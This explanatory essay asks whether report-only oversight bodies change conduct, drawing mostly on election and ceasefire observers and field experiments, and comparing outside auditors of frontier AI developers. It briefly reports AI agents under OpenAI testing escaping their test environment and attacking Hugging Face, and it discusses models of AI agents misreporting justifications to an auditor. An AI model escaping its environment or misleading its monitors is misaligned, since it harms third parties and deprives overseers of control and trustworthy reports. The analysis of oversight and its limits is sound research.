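# Can oversight bodies that only observe and report constrain frontier AI developers?

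## What it means to observe and report without the power to sanction

A report-only body is an oversight body that may observe, investigate and publish but cannot forbid, halt or penalise anything. Election observers, ceasefire monitors and many of the outside groups that examine artificial intelligence (AI) companies work under this limit. Governments, researchers and companies have proposed or set up several report-only bodies for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. (Each law that covers these companies sets its own threshold for who counts.) Whether such bodies can change what a frontier developer does is an open question, and AI oversight is too new for its own record to settle the question.

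Election and ceasefire observers have a longer record. The UN's guidance on mediating ceasefires (2022) lists a military observer group in India and Pakistan that dates from 1949. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) began sending small teams to observe elections in the early 1990s. By 2005, more than twenty organisations had agreed on common rules for election observation in the *Declaration of Principles for International Election Observation* (2005, hosted by the ACE Project).

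### The ladder of powers

Oversight bodies of any kind hold some mix of six powers, which run roughly from weakest to strongest:

1. Observe: be present, or have instruments and records that show what is going on.
2. Investigate: go back to a particular event, question people and establish what happened.
3. Publish: tell people outside the observed organisation.
4. Recommend: propose changes that nobody has to adopt.
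5. Forbid: halt an action or withhold permission for it.
6. Punish: fine, disqualify or prosecute.

A report-only body stops after the fourth. The OSCE's *Election Observation Handbook* shows how strictly observers can keep to this limit. An observer who sees someone stuffing a ballot box may raise it with the polling officials and must report it to the mission at once, but may not give instructions or overrule a decision. Missions do not certify or invalidate results. The OSCE tells its observers never to sign a polling station's results sheet, even where national law allows it.

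Levine and Davis-Roberts write in *How More Robust Election Observation Could Help Save U.S. Elections* that domestic nonpartisan observers sometimes alert officials to a problem during voting, such as campaigning at a polling place, whereas international observers usually leave correction to others and report afterwards. OSCE observers are international but may also point out an irregularity on the spot. Whichever kind of observer raises a problem, the official decides what to do about it.

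Some report-only bodies also lack the power to check information or the power to publish findings. According to the UN, monitors in the early stages of a ceasefire may gather reports without any means of checking them. Ceasefire investigators often work in strict confidence and give their findings to a political committee rather than publishing them.

An observer can put some pressure on a government by staying away or leaving. The OSCE, for example, may decide not to deploy election-day observers if a government's restrictions make credible observation impossible. This is a little like a penalty, but it hurts the government only if the government valued the observers' presence.

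### How an election observation mission works

In 1990, OSCE members gave one another a standing invitation to observe their elections, though in practice a government still writes to the OSCE's election office before a vote. Some months ahead of the vote, a small team spends several days in the country to judge whether a mission would be useful and what form it should take. For a full mission, ten to fifteen analysts then open an office in the capital six to eight weeks before election day. They study the election law, measure media coverage and follow complaints through the courts.

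Long-term observers arrive about a week after the office opens. They spread out across the regions in pairs of mixed nationality, meet officials, parties and civic groups, and usually report every week. Short-term observers come for about a week around the vote. They also work in pairs, visiting polling stations and filling in a form at each. After the polls close, each pair watches the count at a single station.

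The mission normally releases a preliminary statement at a press conference on the afternoon after election day, when officials may still be counting votes and courts have seldom ruled on the complaints. A final report with recommendations follows about two months after the election process ends, when the winners may already be in office.

All of this depends on host consent, meaning the observed party's power to admit the observer, set its terms or end its work. The organisations behind the Declaration tried to fix the terms in advance by agreeing that nobody should organise a mission unless the host government guarantees access to every stage of the election, requires no nondisclosure agreements, stays out of the choice of observers and lets the mission publish without interference. They also ruled out funding from the host government. A government can still refuse these terms, but it is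 harder for it to admit observers and then restrict what they publish.

### How a ceasefire monitoring mission works

A ceasefire monitoring mission has at least two hosts, which were recently fighting each other. Its mandate usually comes from the ceasefire agreement, in which the parties settle who will monitor and on what terms. The monitors may be the parties themselves, an outside third party that all sides accept, or joint teams. In the UN's generic model, local teams report to regional committees, which report to a principal monitoring committee, which reports to a political body that oversees the peace agreement. Local teams and committees settle the disputes they can and refer the rest to the level above.

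Monitors patrol, inspect sites, read technical sensors, talk to local people and write reports, often daily or weekly. The UN distinguishes between monitoring, verification and investigation. Monitoring means tracking whether the parties comply with the agreement. Verification means checking whether an alleged incident took place and whether it broke the agreement. Investigation goes further and may establish who was responsible.

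That last step matters because of attribution, a public statement of who committed a violation. A monitor who reports a fresh shell crater in a village has recorded a violation, but attributing it means reporting which side's battery fired the shell, which gives that side an accusation to answer. In the UN's description, the oversight body usually assigns blame after reviewing an investigation, and the monitors themselves may never do so.

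The contents of the reports can also depend on the host's consent. When the parties write periodic reports jointly, they have to agree on what to include. The OSCE's mission in Ukraine published its regular reports, while other missions have sent theirs only to the parties and sponsoring governments.

### The AI counterparts

Outside evaluators test AI models or examine a company's conduct, usually with the company's cooperation. In July 2026, for example, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then brought in the research organisation METR, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). At the top of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state that the work involved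 a total of six days on OpenAI's premises and covered a fixed range of dates, and that OpenAI made no redactions important to their conclusions beyond those they point out.

Several bills would create licensed auditors to do this sort of work regularly and against a standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) offers the fullest design, in which independent experts with deep access to non-public information would verify developers' safety and security claims. It also proposes an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, which would penalize careless auditors but not careless developers. According to the paper, developers currently grant access through bespoke contracts and can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication.

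Government offices that receive incident reports fit this category less closely. California's SB 53, for instance, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. An office that receives such reports need not inspect the developer, so it relies heavily on what the developer notices and reports.

Election observers will not go on a mission if they have to sign a nondisclosure agreement. Brundage and colleagues, by contrast, accept restrictive agreements for some material, because a full account of a developer's security could help a thief and a full account of its training methods could help a competitor. They propose publishing a summary or redacted version and giving the complete report to the company's leadership and, in some cases, to regulators. Outsiders would then have to trust that the published version is fair.

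| | Election observation mission | Ceasefire monitoring mission | Outside AI evaluator or auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who admits the observer | The host government, by invitation | The conflict parties, by agreement | Usually the developer, by contract |
| What it can see | The campaign, the law, the media, and a sample of polling stations and counts | What patrols, sensors and local sources reach, within the access the parties allow | The systems, records and staff that the terms of access cover |
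| Who reads the report | The public, the host government and other governments | The parties and the oversight body; the public in some missions | The public, often in shortened form; the developer's leadership and sometimes regulators in full |
| Who could act on it | Election authorities, courts, voters, donors, other governments | The parties, the oversight body, outside governments | The developer's board, regulators, insurers, investors, customers |

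Follow-on action is anything the people in the bottom row do because of a report. A report-only body can bring about a penalty only through follow-on action, which it cannot order. In 1999, OSCE governments promised to follow up promptly on the election office's recommendations. Even so, as a rule of thumb, the office may advise against another mission to a country that ignored its last recommendations, because the new ones would probably repeat them.

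### Deterrence, displacement and legitimation

Observers can deter misconduct by their presence, before anyone reads their report. Practitioners expect this effect. The Declaration's signatories write of "deterring and exposing irregularities and fraud", and the UN describes a credible third party as typically a deterrent to ceasefire violations. These are statements of purpose from organisations that do or support the work, not measurements of deterrence.

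Displacement means shifting misconduct to a place, time or method that the observer does not cover. A party boss who learns which polling stations the observers will visit can send the fake ballots to the others. This is presumably one reason the OSCE tells short-term observers to disclose their election-day route only to the long-term observers in charge of their area. Similarly, an AI developer whose auditor examines only released products could take its risks with models it uses internally. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover internal use too.

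Legitimation is the credit an observed party gains from being observed, whether or not its conduct deserves it. The OSCE warns that nobody should take the mere presence of observers as adding legitimacy to an election. The Declaration goes further, stating that an organisation should not send a mission where people are likely to read its presence as approval of a clearly undemocratic process. These warnings show that experienced observers take the danger seriously, but not how often it occurs. The problem is more delicate for AI audits because they are partly meant to give developers credit. Brundage and colleagues hope that audits will give customers, insurers and investors justified confidence in a developer, but the problem arises when they become more confident than the audit justifies.

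All three can happen at once. A government might cheat less in the capital, cheat more in the provinces, and get favorable press coverage for having invited observers.

An observer constrains a developer if the developer behaves better than it would have without the observer. Nobody can directly observe what the developer would have done otherwise. The comparison also has to cover all of the developer's conduct, because otherwise moving bad conduct to where the observer isn't looking would count as success. An accurate and widely read report can inform the public without constraining the developer it describes, if the developer acts as it would have anyway.

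### Why a clean report does not show deterrence

The observers' effect on misconduct is the difference between how much there would have been without them and how much there is with them. Their report covers only the misconduct they managed to see, and it contains no direct information about how much would have occurred without them.

Suppose officials in a district of 100 polling stations would stuff ballot boxes at 20 of them if nobody watched. Observers cover half the stations, including 10 of those 20. If the officials are deterred at the 10 observed stations and go ahead at the others, the amount of fraud (M₁) is 10, and the observers have prevented half the fraud. If the officials instead move those 10 operations to stations without observers, or later alter the same number of results at the tabulation centre, M₁ is still 20 and the observers have prevented none. In a neighbouring district,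 the officials never meant to cheat, so there is no fraud with or without observers. The observers see no fraud in any of these cases and could write the same report each time.

It is just as easy to make the reverse mistake and conclude from a damning report that the observers did little good. If the officials had cut their fraud from 20 stations to 5 because they were being watched, and the observers had caught all 5, the report would be damning even though the observers had prevented fraud at 15 stations.

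Limited coverage makes the problem worse in practice. In the OSCE's experience, election fraud is more likely during the count or the tabulation of results than during voting. But a team of observers visits many polling stations during the day and watches the count at only one, so the mission collects far fewer observation forms on counting than on voting.

Another weakness of AI audits is how much the auditor must take on trust. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company, and only at the top level could they rule out significant deception by it. Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at the first level and consider the upper two not yet feasible. A developer could therefore pass a first-level audit because it behaved well or because it withheld damaging information.

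Each case lacks a comparison with similar places or organisations that had no observer, and a careless comparison can mislead as badly as having none. The OSCE tends to send full missions where public confidence in the election is low, and may send nobody where confidence is high. Observed elections could therefore look more fraudulent than unobserved ones even if the observers had prevented a good deal of fraud. It may also stay away from countries that offer voters no real choice, which would make observed elections look less fraudulent by comparison.

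## Models of how a report can change behaviour

Some idea of how a report could change behaviour makes it easier to compare observed elections with unobserved ones. Observers who only report cannot impose penalties themselves, so a government or company that stands to gain from misconduct has to guess whether the observers will find out and, if they do, whether anyone else will act.

### The deterrence condition

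Let *G* be what the misconduct is worth to the party considering it, *p* the chance that observers detect and report it, *a* the chance that someone acts on the report, and *L* the loss if they do. A party that cares only about these four quantities will hold back when

*p* × *a* × *L* > *G*

The left-hand side is the expected loss. *G* might be a politician's better chance of staying in office, or the weeks an AI developer saves by skipping a safety test. For the developer, *L* might be the fines and lost contracts that follow if regulators and customers respond.

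If *G* = 10, *L* = 100, and *p* and *a* are both 0.1, the expected loss is 0.1 × 0.1 × 100 = 1, so the party gains from misconduct. If a much larger mission raises *p* to 0.8, the expected loss rises to 8, which is still less than 10, and the misconduct continues. Even perfect detection would only bring the party to break-even. If *a* is 0.3 instead, the same improvement in detection raises the expected loss from 3 to 24, which deters the misconduct. With *p* at 0.8, the observers deter misconduct only if *a* is above 0.125.

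On this account, even observers who are good at detecting misconduct should change very little if nobody acts on their reports. It would count against the condition if misconduct fell anyway among people who knew that nothing would follow, because shame or professional pride, which the formula leaves out, would then be affecting their behaviour. But misconduct could also fall because the party has overestimated its risks, since *p* and *a* are the party's own estimates. A government hosting its first observer mission could easily overestimate both and correct its estimates by the next election, in which case early deterrence would fade.

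*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) gives a similar condition for AI agents that must justify their proposed actions to an auditor. An agent gains *V* if the auditor lets a non-compliant action through and loses *L* if an audit exposes it. When honest and misleading justifications take equal effort to produce, misreporting no longer yields a net gain once *p* × (*V* + *L*) reaches *V*. This condition is more favourable to the auditor because the penalty follows detection automatically, so *a* is in effect 1, and because an agent that gets caught also forfeits its gain. Forfeiture matters more when the penalty is small. With *V* = 10 and *L* = 100, it lowers the detection rate needed only from 0.10 to about 0.09. If *L* is also 10, a detection rate of 0.5 is enough with forfeiture, but without it no detection rate makes cheating a net loss. When a body can only report, the cheat usually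 keeps the gain, since a critical report does not by itself remove a president from office or take back the weeks a developer saved.

Both conditions treat the probability of detection as fixed, which can mislead. In a classical inspection game, the inspector also has costs and responds to what the other side does. Suppose an inspection costs 1 and catching a cheat is worth 5 to the inspector. Inspecting is then worthwhile only if at least one party in five cheats, and the cheating rate settles at that level. The inspection rate settles where cheating just breaks even, which is one in three if *a* = 0.3, *L* = 100 and inspections always detect cheating. If *L* doubles, the inspection rate halves to one in six, but the cheating rate stays at one in five. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) has the same result, known as the "paradox of penalties", for a pair of AI models in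 which one solves problems and the other audits its work. An election mission that commits to its coverage in advance avoids the paradox for that election, but it could return over the years if donors cut the budget for observers who keep finding nothing.

### When there is somewhere else to cheat

If there is also a second site that the observers barely cover, with *p* at 0.1 and *a* at 0.3, the expected loss from cheating is 24 at the watched site and 3 at the second. Cheating would leave the party 14 worse off at the watched site but 10 − 3 = 7 better off at the second, before any cost of moving. The party will therefore move its misconduct to the second site if moving costs less than 7, and observers at the watched site would then see what looks like complete success.

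The same observers could do better by dividing their effort. If they can bring *p* to 0.45 at both sites, the expected loss is 13.5 at each, and the party gains nothing by switching sites. Choosing the site for heavy coverage by coin toss works equally well, provided that the party cannot learn the result. Both methods require *a* to be high enough. At *a* = 0.1, an even split gives an expected loss of 4.5 at each site, which is too low to deter the party.

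*Protecting Elections by Recounting Ballots* (2019) describes the same weakness in guarding polling stations, because a manipulator may see which stations are unprotected and concentrate on those. The paper turns to recounts, in which the defender moves after the attacker and can restore votes that the attacker changed. Observers can do neither. In Ghana's 2012 election, parties did move fraud away from observed stations, according to a study abstract that Blattman quotes.

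Observation can also change the form that misconduct takes. *Stealing an election* presents a model in which a party relies on local agents to rig the vote and cannot easily check whether they did the work it paid for. Observers make this shirking problem worse. Violence is harder to hide than fraud, which is normally a disadvantage, but this visibility lets the party confirm that its agents have done their job. Observers can therefore push a party from fraud towards violence, and a mission that counted only stuffed ballot boxes would record this as an improvement.

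### How much a clean report should count for

Suppose that an audience thinks there is a 0.5 chance that a government's or company's conduct is clean, and that clean conduct passes inspection 95% of the time. How far a pass should raise the audience's confidence depends on how often bad conduct passes too. Call that rate *x*. By Bayes' rule, the belief that conduct is clean after a pass is

(0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × *x*)

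| How often bad conduct passes | Belief that conduct is clean after a pass | Belief that conduct is clean after a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.83 | 0.06 |
| 60% | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| 95% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A monitor that passes clean and bad conduct at the same rate provides no information, so its pass should not change anyone's beliefs. The monitor in the middle row passes 60% of bad conduct, which makes its endorsements weak evidence. Its criticism is still strong evidence, because it rarely criticises clean conduct.

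A report can mislead people when they misjudge which row of the table describes the monitor. If they take a 60% monitor for a 20% monitor, their belief will be 0.83 when only 0.61 is justified. If they make the same mistake about a monitor that passes nearly everything, they will also reach 0.83, though they have learned almost nothing. This is pure legitimation, and it requires no false statement. The observer may even have described its methods accurately in an annex that few people read.

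Audiences do seem prone to this mistake. *Competing Verdicts* (Morrison, Savun and colleagues, 2023) points out that citizens and even domestic elites seldom know much about the observer groups. Some low-quality monitors, which endorse bad elections and are also called "zombie monitors" by researchers, belong to well-known regional organisations or have harmless-sounding names. Readers of AI audits have a similar problem. According to Brundage and colleagues, the system cards that developers publish with their models often mention outside evaluators only in general terms and give little detail about their methods. Someone who reads in a system card that a model did well in outside testing may be unable to tell which row of the table applies.

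Monitors may also become laxer because their audience is trusting. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2009), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, modelled rating agencies that gain business by understating the risk of the financial products they rate. The agencies inflate ratings more when more investors take ratings at face value, and when the agencies expect less damage to their reputation. The model also covers issuers that buy only the most favourable rating. Such shopping can make even a strict monitor's endorsement less informative. If three monitors each pass bad conduct only 20% of the time and judge independently, a bad actor has a 49% chance of getting at least one pass. If it publicises that pass and hides the other results, an audience that knows about this selection should put the probability that the actor is good at about 0.67, while an audience that doesn't know will put it at 0.83.

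If the Bayesian account is right, people who know that a monitor has a lax record should discount its praise, while people who don't know monitors' records should treat them all much alike. There would be less reason to worry about undeserved credit if audiences ignored favourable reports or correctly discounted those from lax monitors. But then it would be hard to explain why governments go to the trouble of inviting lax monitors.

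An endorsement also matters most when people are unsure. A strict monitor's pass can add almost nothing to a prior belief of 0.98, and it raises a prior belief of 0.02 only to about 0.09.

### Why cheating governments invite observers

In October 1958 the dictator Fulgencio Batista asked the United Nations and the Organization of American States to observe Cuba's election, and both declined. In 2009 Iran held an election without international observers, and commentators around the world took their absence as evidence that it was stolen. In *The Pseudo-Democrat's Dilemma*, the political scientist Susan Hyde (2011) tries to explain what changed. By 2006, more than 80% of the world's elections had international monitors, and the leaders who sought them included Robert Mugabe and Slobodan Milošević.

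Hyde borrows from the economics of used cars, in which sellers of good cars need a way to show that their cars are not lemons. Western governments wanted to reward democratising countries with aid, trade and membership of international organisations, and did so more generously after the Cold War. But they could not easily tell which countries were democratising. Hyde distinguishes true democrats, who do not rig elections and who leave office when they lose, from pseudo-democrats, who cheat when they are unsure of winning and do not give up power willingly. True democrats had little to fear from a report, so they began inviting observers as a way to show that they were not pseudo-democrats.

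The formal version, in the book's appendix, gives each type of leader a threshold. Let *A* be the extra benefits for a leader whom outsiders accept as a democrat, and *Y* the cost of letting foreigners judge a national election, which Hyde calls a sovereignty cost. A true democrat who wins with probability *w* invites observers if

*w* × *A* > *Y*

A pseudo-democrat has a better chance of winning, *v*, because of the fraud. But observers may catch the fraud, with probability *d*, and cheating in front of them costs an extra amount *C*. The pseudo-democrat invites them if

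*v* × (1 − *d*) × *A* > *Y* + *C*

As an illustration, let *Y* = 1, *C* = 3, *w* = 0.5, *v* = 0.9 and *d* = 0.5. True democrats invite observers once *A* exceeds 2, and pseudo-democrats once it exceeds about 8.9. If *A* is 5, only true democrats invite observers, so an invitation is excellent evidence of honesty. If *A* is 10, both types do, so an invitation loses most of its value as a signal and outsiders have to read the observers' report to learn much. Refusal becomes very informative, because every true democrat has reason to invite observers. Hyde calls it a "de facto admission of guilt". The appendix is a little more cautious, in that outsiders respond to an unexpected refusal by returning to their initial belief that the leader is a true democrat, which Hyde sets below one half, low enough for them to withhold the benefits. A pseudo-democrat who refuses observers is therefore certain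 to forgo the benefits, while one who invites them may escape detection and receive them.

The thresholds also show that observers who are more likely to catch fraud get fewer invitations. If their chance of catching it rises from 0.5 to 0.9, pseudo-democrats in the example will not invite them until *A* exceeds 44. Hyde accepts the implication that observers who had detected all fraud from the start would never have been invited to the worst elections. Observation spread to places where it could do some good partly because cheats thought they could fool the observers. An AI auditor that works by invitation would face the same trade-off between strictness and access.

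Hyde derives twelve predictions from the theory. Governments that invited observers early should have been more democratic than average, and the difference should have shrunk as others copied them. Before 1989, the governments that invited observers should have been allies of the United States and other Western countries, because only allies could expect a reward. Countries that the United States supports for strategic reasons should invite observers less often, and Egypt fits this prediction. Governments that refuse observers or receive a damning report should lose benefits.

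According to Hyde, Judith Kelley offers a rival explanation in which campaigners and other advocates built the norm and pressed governments to adopt it. Evidence of such pressure before the invitations began would count heavily against Hyde's explanation, but Hyde finds little. The United Nations turned down many invitations between the 1950s and 1990 because it considered election monitoring a violation of sovereignty, and former US president Jimmy Carter was at first reluctant to observe elections. The early initiative seems to have come from the governments whose elections were being judged.

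Hyde's argument would also fail if observers did not hurt governments that cheat, because honest and cheating governments could then invite them equally easily, and an invitation would not distinguish between them. Experiments at polling stations are therefore relevant to this theory about diplomacy, because they measure whether cheats lose votes when observers are present. The argument would also be weaker if donors did not care what the reports contained. *Blaming the Refs* has some evidence on this from a simulated meeting in which US foreign policy professionals discussed a disputed Kenyan election. Critical observer reports lowered their opinion of the election, but when the Kenyan government disputed the criticism, they viewed the election more favourably and were less inclined to punish the government, for instance by suspending aid. In terms of the deterrence condition, a government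 can lower *a* by disputing the observers' criticism.

### Reports as a way to coordinate protest

Citizens, as well as donors, might act on a report. In the same research, Kenyan citizens also thought worse of the election after reading observers' criticism, and the government's rebuttals did not persuade them. Susan Hyde and Nikolay Marinov's 2014 account of election observation is about what such citizens can do.

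Protest after a stolen election requires coordination. If a thousand people would each march only if they expected at least 300 others to join them, all of them may be certain that the government cheated and still stay at home, because nobody knows what the others believe or intend. A statement from a respected observer mission can bring them onto the streets even if it only confirms what they suspected, because it reaches them all at once and they know that it does. Morrison and colleagues summarise Hyde and Marinov as making a similar claim, that observers' reports help citizens overcome this problem and defend democratic rules when a government breaks them. Leaders who expect that response have a reason to hold honest elections and to leave when they lose, which makes democracy "self-enforcing" even though the observers supply only information.

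For this to work, people have to hear the report, believe it and expect others to believe it. Protest also has to harm the government. *L* is small for a regime that can easily clear the streets, however well its citizens coordinate.

*Elections, Protest, and Alternation of Power* (2013) makes a similar prediction with a slightly different model, in which people use the election result and the monitor's report together to judge how popular the incumbent is. For any given result, more reported fraud means less real support, which leads to more protest, and the incumbent steps down only if the report alleges enough fraud. Reports have their largest effects after close elections. If the official result is a landslide, people may conclude that the incumbent is popular even after subtracting the alleged fraud, so a worse report makes little difference.

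Hyde and Marinov predict more protest after observers condemn an election than after an equally fraudulent election that observers did not condemn. The comparison needs equally fraudulent elections because blatant fraud makes both criticism and protest more likely, so the two would be correlated even if nobody read the reports. Their account would be weaker if protest depended on the amount of fraud and not on the reports.

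Morrison and colleagues accept that criticism encourages protest but find that governments have an easy defence in observers who contradict the critics. They found that when at least one mission criticised an election after 1990, another contradicted it 46% of the time. Azerbaijan had more than twenty observer groups at its 2013 election. The 46% figure challenges Hyde and Marinov's earlier claim that criticism from one reputable group is "usually sufficient" to cast doubt on an election.

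The Bayesian table shows how this could work. Criticism from a strict monitor lowers the belief that an election was clean from 0.5 to 0.06. If a monitor that passes nearly everything then endorses the election, the belief stays at 0.06 when the public knows how lenient that monitor is, but rises to 0.23 when the public mistakes it for another strict one. Most people in the misled public would still think the election was probably stolen, but they would be less sure of it and less sure that others agreed, which is what matters for a protest.

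A survey experiment in Turkey supports this. Morrison and colleagues showed some people only criticism from observers and others competing verdicts. Those who saw competing verdicts thought better of the election and were less supportive of protest. Across 115 countries, the researchers estimate about twelve protests or other contentious events after unanimous criticism and fewer than two after a split verdict. Their results narrow Hyde and Marinov's claim without overturning it. A critical report can bring people together if it is the only verdict they hear, and a government that can choose its observers has some control over whether they hear others.

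### The election monitor's curse

If reports can start protests, they can also start violence, and post-election violence tends to be more common when monitors expose fraud. Luo and Rozenas (2018) argue in *The Election Monitor's Curse* that this pattern should be expected when monitoring succeeds, though many people would count it as a failure.

In one model of election monitoring, incumbents consider the possible reaction when deciding whether to cheat, and losers decide whether to fight after hearing from the monitors. When monitors expose a fraudulent election, violence becomes more likely. Incumbents know this, so fewer of them cheat, and fewer losers then have a reason to fight.

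Suppose, for example, that without monitors, 40 elections in 100 are fraudulent. The losers are often unsure what happened, and violence follows 10 of the 40. With monitors, only 10 elections in 100 are fraudulent, but the monitors expose the fraud and violence follows 6 of them. The number of violent elections has fallen from 10 to 6, while the risk of violence after a fraudulent election has risen from 25% to 60%. Anyone who looked only at the elections that monitors condemned would think that monitoring had increased violence.

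The result depends on the monitors being willing to publish. Hyde avoids this problem by assuming that observers' reports depend only on the quality of the election. Luo and Rozenas instead give the monitors aims of their own. In their model, monitors who do not try to prevent violence can be effective only if they are unbiased, while those who do must be moderately biased against the government. This is probably because a monitor who wants peace will be tempted to play down fraud once it has happened, since exposing it could get people killed. Incumbents can anticipate this and cheat. Some bias against the government offsets the temptation and makes the threat of exposure believable again. Luo and Rozenas conclude that monitors who are indifferent to violence can be better at preventing it, and that slightly biased monitors can be more credible than those who try to be impartial.

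This conclusion is uncomfortable for organisations that value both impartiality and peace. The theory could also become an excuse, because it turns an apparent failure into a sign of success. But it makes predictions that could turn out wrong. Fraud and violence should both be lower on average across all monitored elections, including the quiet ones, than they would have been without monitors. If violence rose after critical reports and fraud did not fall, the monitors would be causing harm with no benefit. The theory would also explain less in countries where incumbents have little to fear from unrest, since it depends on the prospect of violence deterring them.

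There is some evidence of the temptation that Luo and Rozenas describe. Morrison and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Judith Kelley as finding that well-known Western monitors tended to gloss over malpractice in countries at risk of civil war. On Luo and Rozenas's account, a government that notices this can cheat more safely where peace is most fragile.

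## Field experiments and natural experiments with election observers

Observer missions choose which elections to attend, so elections with and without observers differ in many other ways. Polling stations within a single election are easier to compare. If observers visit stations chosen at random, the visited and unvisited stations should be alike on average beforehand, and any large difference in their results is probably due to the observers. In a field experiment, researchers make the random selection themselves. In a natural experiment, they find a case where someone else assigned the observers for reasons unrelated to the outcome.

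Few of these studies measure fraud directly, because the people who commit it try to hide it. Most rely on official figures for votes, turnout or registration. Stuffing ballot boxes raises a party's recorded vote, so if observers stop it, the party's vote should be lower at the polling stations they visit.

### Armenia, 2003

Armenia held six elections between independence in 1991 and the 2003 presidential election, none with a reputation for being democratic. In 2003, President Robert Kocharian ran for re-election, and witnesses reported ballot-box stuffing, vote buying and repeat voting. The OSCE sent 233 observers to the first round in February and 193 to the runoff two weeks later.

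The mission gave each team a list of polling stations. According to Hyde, the staff who wrote the lists wanted to cover the whole country without sending two teams to the same place, and they knew little about any station except its location. Hyde argues that the assignment was close to random, although the staff did not formally randomize it.

In the first round, Kocharian's average vote share was 54.2% at stations without observers and 5.9 percentage points lower at stations with them. In the runoff the gap was only about 2 points. This gap is hard to interpret because observers had visited a third of the runoff's unobserved stations in the first round, and those visits seem to have had a lasting effect. Among stations that the observers skipped in the runoff, Kocharian did about 4 points worse at the ones they had visited two weeks earlier. Officials there may have expected the observers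 to come back.

Kocharian won 49.48% of the first-round vote in Armenia, just short of the majority he needed to avoid a runoff. Hyde (2007), in *The Observer Effect in International Politics*, calculates that observers visited 42% of polling stations and lowered his national share by about 2.4 points, enough to have caused the runoff. He won the runoff anyway. The calculation assumes that the observers' presence did not change the amount of fraud at the other 58% of stations. If Kocharian's supporters had moved their fake ballots to those stations, the gap between observed and unobserved stations would have widened without changing his national total. The Armenian data cannot rule this out.

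The other weak point is how observers were assigned to polling stations. They visited 70% of stations in the capital, Yerevan, but only 26% in the region of Shirak, so Kocharian might have done worse at observed stations simply because he was less popular in the capital. Controlling for whether stations were urban or near the disputed territory of Nagorno-Karabakh reduces the estimate only slightly, to 5.5 points.

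Hyde also checked whether the stations that observers visited in the runoff had already differed from the others in the first round, and found no significant difference. However, the check could have missed a small one. About 58% of the stations visited in the runoff had also had observers in the first round, compared with 34% of the others. If a first-round visit lowered Kocharian's share by 5.9 points, his first-round share should have been about 1.4 points lower in the group that observers visited in the runoff, but the check was not sensitive enough to confirm that difference. The check is less likely to have missed a difference large enough to explain the whole result.

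### Indonesia, 2004

A year later, the Carter Center, an American organisation that observes elections, let Hyde randomise most of its teams' destinations for Indonesia's presidential runoff between President Megawati Sukarnoputri and Susilo Bambang Yudhoyono. The Center's staff picked cities and districts that were safe and accessible. Within each, Hyde selected villages and neighbourhoods at regular intervals from a full list.

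The teams reached fewer than a quarter of the villages assigned to them. Hyde compared all assigned villages with all unassigned ones, whether or not a team visited, because villages that are hard to find may also vote differently, which would have skewed a comparison of visited villages with the rest. Megawati received about 6.5% more votes in the assigned villages, or 91 extra votes in an average village. If the entire difference came from the villages that observers reached, a visit raised her vote by about 32%, or 446 votes. Yudhoyono's vote did not change significantly.

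Hyde had not expected observers to help the incumbent, Megawati. Few people thought there would be much fraud, and she lost the election and left office peacefully. Hyde's preferred explanation is that observers kept polling stations open longer. Stations had to stay open until 1 p.m. unless everyone on their list had voted, in which case they could close at 11:30, but some closed early even though people on their list had not voted. Observers often mentioned that they might return later, which probably persuaded officials to stay open. Megawati's supporters seem to have been less eager to vote, so the extra time would have helped them most.

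This explanation is plausible, but Hyde proposed it after seeing the result, and the size of the effect is hard to explain. Indonesia had about 155 million eligible voters and more than 500,000 polling stations, or roughly 300 voters per station. The average village in the study had 5,600 registered voters, so it had about 18 stations, and observers typically entered one or two of them. If their visits added 446 votes at those stations alone, nearly everyone registered there must have been an extra Megawati voter. Either word of the visit spread through the village, or the true effect was much smaller. The margin of error runs from about 6% to 58%. The experiment is some evidence that observers make officials follow procedure even in a fairly clean election, but the 32% figure deserves little weight.

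### Russia, 2011

In Russia's parliamentary election of 4 December 2011, Ruben Enikolopov and colleagues randomly assigned independent observers to 156 of Moscow's 3,164 polling stations. According to their abstract, as quoted on the blog Election Updates, they estimate that the true vote share of the ruling party, United Russia, was at least 11 percentage points lower than the official one. They say "at least" because observers may not have stopped all the fraud at the stations they watched.

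Displacement can explain very little of this gap. The observers covered only 5% of stations, so even if United Russia's supporters had moved all the prevented fraud to the other 3,000 or so, they would have raised the party's average there by only about 0.6 points. For the same reason, the observers can have changed the city's overall result by only about half a point. The experiment is therefore much better evidence of how much fraud there was in Moscow than of how much the observers prevented.

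The lottery covered only Moscow. Princeton University's *Field experiment finds significant electoral fraud in Moscow* (2013) notes that a fall of 5 points in United Russia's national share would have cost the party its majority, but nobody can infer such a fall from Moscow alone. It also quotes the political scientist Timothy Frye, who says the method is a way to detect one form of fraud, ballot stuffing on election day. Pressure on employees to vote for the ruling party, for example, could affect both groups of stations equally and leave no gap between them.

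*Election observer effects* reports a larger experiment on the same election, in which researchers randomly assigned 768 observers to polling stations in 21 Russian cities. The effects on turnout and on United Russia's vote were small. Both findings can be true, because there may have been less ballot stuffing in the other cities, or the people doing it may have been less worried about witnesses. Either way, 11 points is not a good estimate of an observer's effect at a typical Russian polling station.

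### Afghanistan, 2010

Observers at a polling station cannot see what happens to its results afterwards. In Afghanistan's parliamentary election of September 2010, staff counted votes at each polling centre, recorded them on a form, and sent copies to a provincial centre, where other officials added up the totals. Callen and Long (2015), in *Institutional Corruption and Election Fraud*, studied cheating during this later stage.

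Callen and Long photographed the results forms at polling centres on the morning after the vote and compared them with the figures that the election commission later published. In a clean election, the forms and the published figures would match. They differed at 78% of the polling locations where the comparison was possible.

The experiment tested whether a warning would reduce this fraud. On election day, field staff delivered a letter to the managers of 238 polling centres, randomly chosen from 471. The letter explained that researchers would photograph the results forms the next day to document any changes. The staff tried to photograph the forms at all 471 centres, but the other managers did not know that they were coming. The experiment therefore measured the effect of telling managers that changes could be proved, rather than the effect of an observer's presence.

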